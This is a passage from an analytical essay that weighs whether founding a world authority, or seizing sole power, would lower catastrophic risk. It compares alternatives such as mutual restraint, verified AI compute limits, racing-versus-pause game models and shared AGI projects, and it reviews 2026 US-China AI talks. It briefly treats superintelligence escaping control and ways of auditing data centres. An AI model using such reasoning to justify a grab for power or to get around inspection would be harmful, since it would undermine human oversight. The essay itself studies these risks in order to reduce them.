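Thorstad thinks the benefit would be modest. An American government already has some reason to protect the 4% or so of humanity who live in the United States. A world government would have reason to protect everyone, which would make its incentive only about 20 times as strong. Jebari and Adler answer that the main benefit would come from removing the rivalry that makes governments take risks, not from the stronger incentive. That seems right, because a leader who cares deeply about human survival may still build a dangerous weapon for fear that a rival will build it first.

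But they don't estimate how far the risk would fall, and part of their conclusion follows from their definition. They define a world system of governance as one that significantly reduces war between states and greatly helps cooperation, so a world government that failed to do these things wouldn't count. Their definition also includes a union of sovereign states like the European Union, which is much weaker than a world authority. And since they consider only extinction, they leave out the danger of a permanent tyranny that humanity survives.

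### Whether a world state is coming anyway

Some scholars think the world will become united whatever people decide now. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom calls this the singleton hypothesis and considers it more likely true than not. He notes that people have organised themselves into larger and larger groups, from hunting bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and now international bodies. He says better surveillance and lie detection could continue the trend, though cryptography might work against centralised control.

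Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State is Inevitable*, guesses that a world state will emerge within one or two centuries. He expects five stages: a system of states with no common rules, a society of states that recognise each other, a world society, collective security in which all states defend each other against attack, and finally a world state. He thinks each stage is unstable in a way that leads to the next.

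Part of the pressure comes from weapons, which make war more destructive as technology improves. The rest comes from what he calls the struggle for recognition, in which people and nations want others to accept them as equals with rights, sometimes enough to risk their lives for it. A dominant state can refuse to treat a weaker one as an equal, but the weaker one will resist, and holding it down is expensive. Respect from someone you consider inferior isn't worth much either. So he expects states to end up recognising each other. But as long as a great power can withdraw its recognition and attack, a weak nation's equal status depends on the great power's goodwill. Only a world state could make that status an enforceable right.

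Wendt's world state could leave culture, economic policy and local politics to its members. They could even keep national armies, as long as these acted together under binding decisions. The world state needn't look like a national government, and a completed European Union covering the whole world would qualify.

Wendt supports his claim of a trend with an estimate that there were 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC and about 200 today. That decline is large but too slow to support his timetable. Going from 600,000 to 200 takes about 11.6 halvings, or one every 260 years. Going from 200 to one would take another 7.6 halvings, or about 2,000 years at the same average rate. He also notes that the number of states rose in the twentieth century because colonies became independent. Their people won recognition by leaving a larger political unit, which is the opposite of what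 his theory requires. And past unions often formed against an outside enemy, which a union of the whole world would not have.

Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, says Wendt treats a world state as a certainty. In an exchange published as Shannon and Wendt (2005), he objects that a theory with a fixed outcome denies people's power to choose a different one. Wendt had already answered that people can still choose how to reach a world state and can delay it. On his account, though, people could not choose to keep a world of separate states for good.

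The political scientist John Mearsheimer thinks a world state is unlikely for more practical reasons. According to Jebari and Adler, he argues that states won't submit to institutions that powerful rivals can use against them, and that oceans make it too hard for one country to conquer the world. Jebari and Adler reply that satellites, drones and cyberattacks have made distance matter less. That is a fair answer about oceans, but nuclear deterrence would remain an obstacle. Wendt's view is also unusual. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that practically nobody in these debates wants a coercive, centralised world government.

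Even if Wendt is right, that is no reason to seize power now. If a world state will emerge peacefully in 200 years, a dangerous attempt today would at best save humanity from the risks of those 200 years. People who think a world state is inevitable therefore have less reason to hurry than people who think the chance might never come again.

### When an attempt would lower the risk

A simple formula can compare the danger of trying to create a world authority with the danger of not trying. It is only illustrative, since nobody knows the true numbers. Let R be the risk of catastrophe over some long period if nobody tries. If somebody does try, three outcomes are possible.

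| Outcome of the attempt | Chance | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The attempt itself causes a catastrophe | w | 1 |
| The attempt succeeds | s | b |
| The attempt fails harmlessly | 1 − w − s | R |

Here b is the chance that the resulting authority is catastrophic. It has to include disasters that the authority fails to prevent as well as those that it causes. Multiplying each chance by its risk and adding the results gives the total risk if somebody tries:

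w + s·b + (1 − w − s)·R

The attempt is worth making, by this test, if the total is less than R:

w + s·b + R − (w + s)·R < R

Subtracting R from both sides and moving the last term to the right gives:

w + s·b < (w + s)·R

Dividing by w + s gives the break-even condition:

R > (w + s·b)/(w + s)

The first example is a dangerous attempt with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe (w = 0.1), a 30% chance of success (s = 0.3) and, if it succeeds, a 30% chance that the authority is catastrophic (b = 0.3). The threshold is (0.1 + 0.09)/0.4 = 0.475, so the attempt lowers the risk only if the chance of catastrophe without an authority is above 47.5%.

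In a safer attempt, w is 0.02, s is still 0.3 and b is 0.05. The threshold is (0.02 + 0.015)/0.32, or about 11%. If R is Ord's one in six, this attempt would pass the test and the dangerous one would fail it. But the total risk would fall only from 16.7% to 14.8%, mostly because the attempt would probably fail and leave the world as it was.

The threshold can never be lower than b, so if the design is bad enough, even a perfectly safe attempt is not justified. If the authority were a superintelligence with a 10% chance of sharing human values, as in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example, b would be about 0.9, and the threshold in the second case would rise from 11% to about 91%.

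### What the formula leaves out

A failed bid might do harm. If it left rivals more frightened and added five percentage points to the later risk, the threshold in the safer case would rise to (0.035 + 0.68 × 0.05)/0.32, or about 22%, and Ord's estimate of one in six would no longer meet it.

Governments could also cooperate without creating a world authority. If R is 20%, the safer attempt reduces the risk to about 17% (0.035 + 0.68 × 0.2). Treaties, inspections and better safety rules would do just as well if they reduced the risk by three percentage points. An attempt at sole power therefore has to be better than the best available alternative, not just better than doing nothing.

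The formula also treats every catastrophe as equally bad. If tyranny is the only danger b covers, someone who thinks it is half as bad as extinction, because people might one day escape it, could halve b. That would lower the threshold for the dangerous attempt from 48% to 36%. Someone who thinks a permanent tyranny would be worse than extinction should raise b instead. R also grows over longer periods. At one in six per century, it passes 48% after four centuries, but a world authority would also have four centuries in which to go wrong.

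Finally, anyone who wants to found a benevolent world authority is likely to underestimate both w and b, so they may be the wrong person to trust with the calculation. Bostrom calls a related problem the unilateralist's curse. If several actors can each take a drastic step alone, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. Suppose five governments could each make a bid, and each independently has a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that the odds are favourable. The chance that at least one of them makes this mistake is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%.

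These omissions count mostly against a bid for sole power by one state or company, and much less against an authority that all the great powers build together. If the attempt carried no danger of its own, w would be zero and the threshold would be b. An authority with a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe would be far from reliably benevolent, but it would still be better than a world with a 40% chance of destroying itself. If nobody can build a perfect authority, then b is above zero, but an imperfect one could still be better than none.

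## Ways to coordinate without a single ruler

A bid for sole power has to be better than the best alternative, and several writers have proposed alternatives in which states restrain one another without a single ruler. Three questions help to compare these proposals: whether they give rivals less reason to strike first, whether they keep power divided, and whether they can stop a determined violator, such as a government that secretly builds a forbidden weapon. A finished world authority would be very good at stopping violators, but by definition it would not keep power divided.

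### Republics that bind each other

Daniel Deudney sets out the theory behind his nuclear federation in *Bounding Power* (2007). He thinks people need protection both from anarchy, in which nobody can stop their neighbours from attacking them, and from hierarchy, in which nobody can stop their ruler. His solution, which he calls "negarchy", is a system whose members can block but not command one another. He would prefer states to bind one another through shared institutions rather than arm against their rivals, as they usually do.

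His main historical example is the United States between 1787 and 1861. The states gave up the right to make war on each other but kept their own militias, and the federal government had only a small army. In *Federalist* No. 46, Madison estimated that the country could support an army of at most 25,000 or 30,000 men, and that nearly half a million armed citizens could oppose it if it ever served a tyrant.

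The system kept the peace between the states for about seventy years, a period that included the Napoleonic Wars in Europe. It also protected slavery, because the limits that keep a central government from oppressing its member states can also keep it from freeing the people those states oppress. When the southern states seceded, the Union brought them back only through a war that killed at least 600,000 people.

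Nuclear weapons would need a different kind of restraint, such as locks with several keys. Suppose a weapon works only if three independent authorities agree. If each has a 5% chance of wrongly approving an attack, the chance that all three do is about 0.01%. But if each has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing in a real emergency, the chance that at least one blocks the weapon is about 27%. That risk is worth accepting for weapons that nobody should use, and the locks would make a surprise attack much harder. A hidden arsenal would not have these locks, though, so the other members would have to find it and then agree on what to do.

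### Watchers who watch each other

Peterson and colleagues propose a privacy-protecting defence network against nanotechnology attacks, in which machines would stop violators. Eric Drexler called such a network an "active shield" in 1986. The network's devices would also watch each other. If one malfunctioned or somebody took control of it, the others would immediately act against it.

ThinThread, an American surveillance programme, was an early test of a similar way of protecting privacy. William Binney, an official at the National Security Agency, designed it to keep people's data encrypted unless a judge found probable cause to connect them with serious crime. The agency cancelled it shortly before the attacks of September 2001 and eventually adopted a similar system without those protections. A network that many governments ran together would be harder to weaken in this way, because any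 of them could object.

According to Peterson and colleagues, the network would hold "an effective monopoly of force". That comes close to Bostrom's definition of a singleton, but because the network would have no commander, it would be more like his self-enforcing moral code than an empire. People would still have to agree on its rules and on who could change them, and they would need much more secure computers. Peterson and colleagues point out that engineers have known most of the techniques for building largely secure systems since the 1960s and 1970s, but the whole software industry is built on older foundations and has never switched.

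Once all sides had switched on the network together, they would have much less reason to strike first. Until then, as Peterson and colleagues admit, designing it in advance helps create their "Hobbesian trap", because every government could also use a detailed public design to learn about the technology the network was meant to defend against. Sharing the factories as well as the designs might help all sides get ready at the same time, but a country would have to share them while it still had an advantage to lose.

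One proposal for AI is to release many systems that serve different owners and keep one another in check. Its proponents argue that people who can give the first superintelligence the right goals should also be able to stop it from taking over, and could spread the technology widely instead. This is a good answer to an engineer who thinks building a benevolent dictator is necessary, but not to one who wants the power.

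### Limits that outsiders can check

A simpler approach is to agree on limits and let inspectors check that countries keep to them. Two Cold War treaties show how much inspections matter. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned germ weapons but provided no inspections, and the Soviet Union joined while secretly running an enormous programme to develop them. The INF Treaty of 1987 banned a whole class of American and Soviet missiles and let each side inspect the other's bases. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

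Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, claim that governments can limit the development of the most advanced AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. A 2026 report by IFP, the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, describes some possible methods:

- Power meters can help to show what a data centre is doing. Training a large model makes many chips draw power in step, while running a finished model usually takes less power and takes it more evenly.
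- Some chips can already report securely on the code they run, although this ability is limited.
- Inspectors can rerun a random sample of a data centre's work to check that its owner described it truthfully, much as tax authorities audit a few returns.

Random checks can work well with a small sample. Suppose a data centre declares 10,000 jobs and lies about 1% of them. Rerunning 100 jobs gives inspectors about a 63% chance of catching at least one lie, and rerunning 500 gives them more than 99%. But this works only for data centres that inspectors know about. An owner could also disguise training as ordinary use, at some cost, so IFP proposes combining several methods and checking whether the results agree. Some rules may be impossible to verify, such as one that allowed further training only if it made a model safer.

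Limits on computing power also weaken over time. IFP reports that developers may be making training at least ten times more efficient each year. At that rate, a forbidden system that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take 1,000 in two years, and 1,000 chips are much easier to hide.

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI research. IFP thinks "pace" is vague and suggests making the pacing conditional. Experts would set danger thresholds, and developers that crossed one would have an incentive to move people and chips from the riskiest research to safety work or useful applications.

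Verified limits would give rivals less reason to attack, since each could see that the other wasn't about to dominate it, and power would stay divided. Some of IFP's other advice works against this, because it would extend the American lead and give China more reason to fear American domination. IFP wants tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment, which it says could add several months to a lead of about eight months. Measures against distillation could add about seven more months, according to an industry estimate it cites, and in the best case its proposed policies together might extend the lead to more than two years. IFP expects the longer lead to give Washington time and leverage.

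### When a pause is in a state's own interest

A common objection to any such limit is that each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that this stops being true if losing control of superintelligence would be bad enough. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which wants a ban on superintelligence until it is safe.

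In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A pause means taking full precautions. A state that races improves its chance of coming first, but if it wins, there is a 15% risk that its AI escapes control. The model has four main parameters:

- **Capability gap (Δ):** how far the leader is ahead.
- **Winner's advantage (W):** how much worse it is to lose safely than to win safely. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing.
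- **Cost of losing control (C):** how bad a catastrophe would be for both states, compared with the value of a safe win.
- **Technological uncertainty (σ):** how far the result depends on something other than who is ahead.

If both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A state that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ). For example, if the states are level (Δ = 0) and σ is 0.1, racing alone raises a state's chance from 50% to about 82%.

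The table shows one state's expected payoffs, calculated from the paper's formulas for two evenly matched states. W is 1, σ is 0.1 and C is 3, so a catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| **Race** | 0.33 | −0.03 |

Each state should pause if it expects the other to pause and race if it expects the other to race. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Trust, and it has the same form as Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. For level states, it occurs when C is between about 1.6 and 8.9. Below 1.6, both states race, and above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does. Roussel and colleagues call the first of these situations Preemption, although neither state attacks the other in the model, and the second Safe Harmony.

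The fourth situation, Subversion, arises only in an unequal race. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. With C still at 3, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, because it will probably win anyway and racing would add danger. The follower races because that is its best chance of overtaking, and it would pause only if C were above about 3.6.

A smaller prize makes restraint easier. If the prize, W, falls from 1 to 0.7, the two thresholds for level states fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9. More uncertainty can have an even larger effect, because racing is then less likely to decide who wins. With W at 1 and σ raised to 0.2, the thresholds are about 0.8 and 2.2.

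These results weaken the claim that states are bound to race, but a pause in this model doesn't stop anyone from gaining sole power. Two states that both pause are still competing, and one of them eventually wins safely. At W = 1 the loser gets nothing, so it would still have reason to strike first, but the model doesn't include that option. States in the model also choose only once and can't cheat on an agreement.

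In practice, leaders act on how high they believe C to be. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments now take the danger more seriously, citing evidence that includes President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. More recently he has described the technology as "almost completely good", with "some bad elements", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. This suggests that he puts C well below 9.

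### One project with many owners

Countries could also develop the most powerful AI together, so that none has to fear being second. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought propose learning from Intelsat, which built the first global communications satellite network. They think it is a useful addition to the usual models, the Manhattan Project and the physics laboratory CERN, because people will probably use AGI mainly for commerce.

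The United States and ten partners founded Intelsat in 1964. Members paid for the system and voted roughly in proportion to their shares. The American share was about 61% at first, but important decisions also needed support from partners with at least another 12.5% of the votes, so the United States could block decisions but couldn't make important ones alone. A later agreement limited any one member to 40% of the votes. American leaders accepted less control than they could have had, and in return their allies joined the American system instead of building their own.

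The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and helped to found a rival satellite network, Intersputnik, in 1971. Having two networks did no harm. But a shared AI project that left out China would look to Beijing much like an American bid for dominance that other countries had joined, and the first-strike problem would remain.

If all the great powers joined the project, rivals would have little reason to attack, but the project itself could become the sole power. Its members could each take a copy of the finished system, which would divide power but leave each government free to misuse it. Or they could keep one copy and split the key, so that the system would run only if, say, four of five governments agreed. Those four could then use it against the fifth, or against everyone outside the project. The staff might also gain more control than any of the governments, because they would understand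 the system best.

A project divided among several governments is still much safer than one with a single owner, since a would-be dictator would need accomplices in each of several governments. It might even stop violators, if its AI stayed well ahead of any secret rival. But the larger its lead, the closer it would come to being the world authority its members had tried to avoid.

### Preparing to survive second place

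In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to be able to "ride out" the arrival of AGI, whatever course it takes, through resilience and defences against new AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy doesn't rely on winning the race to AGI or on slowing it. It is inspired by the developments that made the nuclear rivalry between the superpowers more stable.

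Missile submarines are a familiar example of such a development, because a country whose submarines can survive an attack has no need to fire early. Michael Mazarr makes a similar argument about AI in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He thinks MAIM's reliance on threats of sabotage reverses the logic of the Cold War, when nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to win by striking first. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and back the promise with hidden, dispersed and well-defended facilities and an assured ability to retaliate.

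Mazarr's proposal depends on his view that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, with no moment when one country could dominate the rest. If he is wrong, and one country pulls far ahead within months, resilience might not be enough. But resilience is useful in many futures, and a country can start building it without anyone else's permission. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, adds a selfish reason to do so. He compares the competition to a marathon in which countries accumulate the benefits of AI minus the harm from accidents and misuse, so a country that handles accidents well could come out ahead.

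Resilience gives both sides less reason to strike and keeps power divided without any new institution. It helps other countries survive a violator but does little to stop one. It also conflicts with verification, because a government that hides and disperses its data centres to protect them from attack also hides them from inspectors. And a rival may not be able to tell whether a country is protecting its AI industry to survive or to win.

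### Enough for everyone

The other way to reduce the temptation is to make conquest less worthwhile. In a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler argued that advanced technology could produce so much wealth that taking a rival's share would add little to what each side gains by sharing.

This example uses invented figures. Two states each have half of the world's wealth, and AI could make the world 1,000 times richer. Each tenfold increase in a state's wealth is worth one point to it. If they share, each becomes 1,000 times richer, which is worth 3 points. A state that took everything would become 2,000 times richer, which is worth about 3.3 points. If a failed attempt left it no richer than today, trying to take everything would be better than sharing only if the chance of success was above 91%.

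The argument is much weaker for a state that values each extra unit of wealth equally, since it would need only a 50% chance. It is weaker still if leaders care about having more than their rivals. Military security depends on relative strength, so a government that becomes 1,000 times richer can still lose a war to one that becomes 2,000 times richer. Norman Angell argued in *The Great Illusion* (1910) that conquest no longer paid in an economy as connected as Europe's. He was largely right about the profits, but the First World War began four years later.

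Shared gains also don't solve the commitment problem, because a leader can promise its rivals a share of the fortune and then keep it all once it is supreme. So Drexler's argument works best alongside an arrangement that keeps power divided, where the prospect of shared gains gives governments a good reason to accept the restraints and stick to them.

### What governments had agreed by late 2026

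In September, Washington and Beijing agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compared the channel to a nuclear hotline. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

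Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), gave a more general account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks contained the agreement Bessent described.

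Back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. This was a real change for a president who had resisted new rules, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details about what the guardrails would contain, how they would apply or when the two governments would negotiate them.

Wider diplomacy has moved even more slowly. On 21 November a United Nations conference in Geneva agreed to work for two more years on a possible accord on weapons that select and attack targets without human control. Seven countries had wanted to start negotiating rules at once. One critic complained in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) that countries have been discussing these weapons for 14 years. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking anything stronger.

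AI companies have gone further than governments in some ways. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks to strengthen its safeguards. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued. A few hours after Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far superintelligence should surpass humans.

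These are all talks or voluntary pledges. A company or government can drop a pledge when it becomes inconvenient, and outsiders may not find out. An enforceable limit needs a rule clear enough to show what counts as a violation, a way for others to detect violations, and a penalty that the violator can't avoid. Amodei said that only a law could ensure that every company complied. But an American law would not bind China, and the public agreements between the two governments don't limit how capable an AI either may build.

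### Too slow or too weak

The main objection to all these designs is that they may take too long to build and then fail to stop anyone determined to break them. The Baruch Plan never became a treaty. The INF negotiations took six years, and the treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of having built a banned missile. The two countries had destroyed their old missiles under inspection, but nobody could force Russia to give up a new one. If the efficiency of AI training really improved tenfold each year, the computing needed for a forbidden system would fall to a millionth of its initial level during six years of talks.

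Punishment would also be useless after a successful bid for sole power, because the violator would be too strong to punish. Suppose a secret project needs 12 months to gain an unbeatable lead. If inspectors take 6 months to find it and other governments take 4 more to agree on a response, those governments can act with 2 months to spare. If better methods cut the project's time to 8 months, the same response comes 2 months too late.

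Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, suggests a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which wouldn't require trust. Agreeing in advance on how to respond to each warning sign would save some of those 4 months. Governments could save more by giving a permanent body the power to act at once, but a body that could reliably stop any great power would closely resemble the minimal authority that bans a few things and leaves the rest alone. So stronger enforcement makes it harder to keep power divided.

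The complaint about speed applies at least as much to a world authority created by consent. States that need six years to agree on missiles would probably need much longer to agree on a common government. The only faster route might be for one state or company to seize power, but that is also the route most likely to provoke an attack. Partial measures can also begin before states agree on the rest. For example, the United States and China could start by each testing power meters in one data centre.
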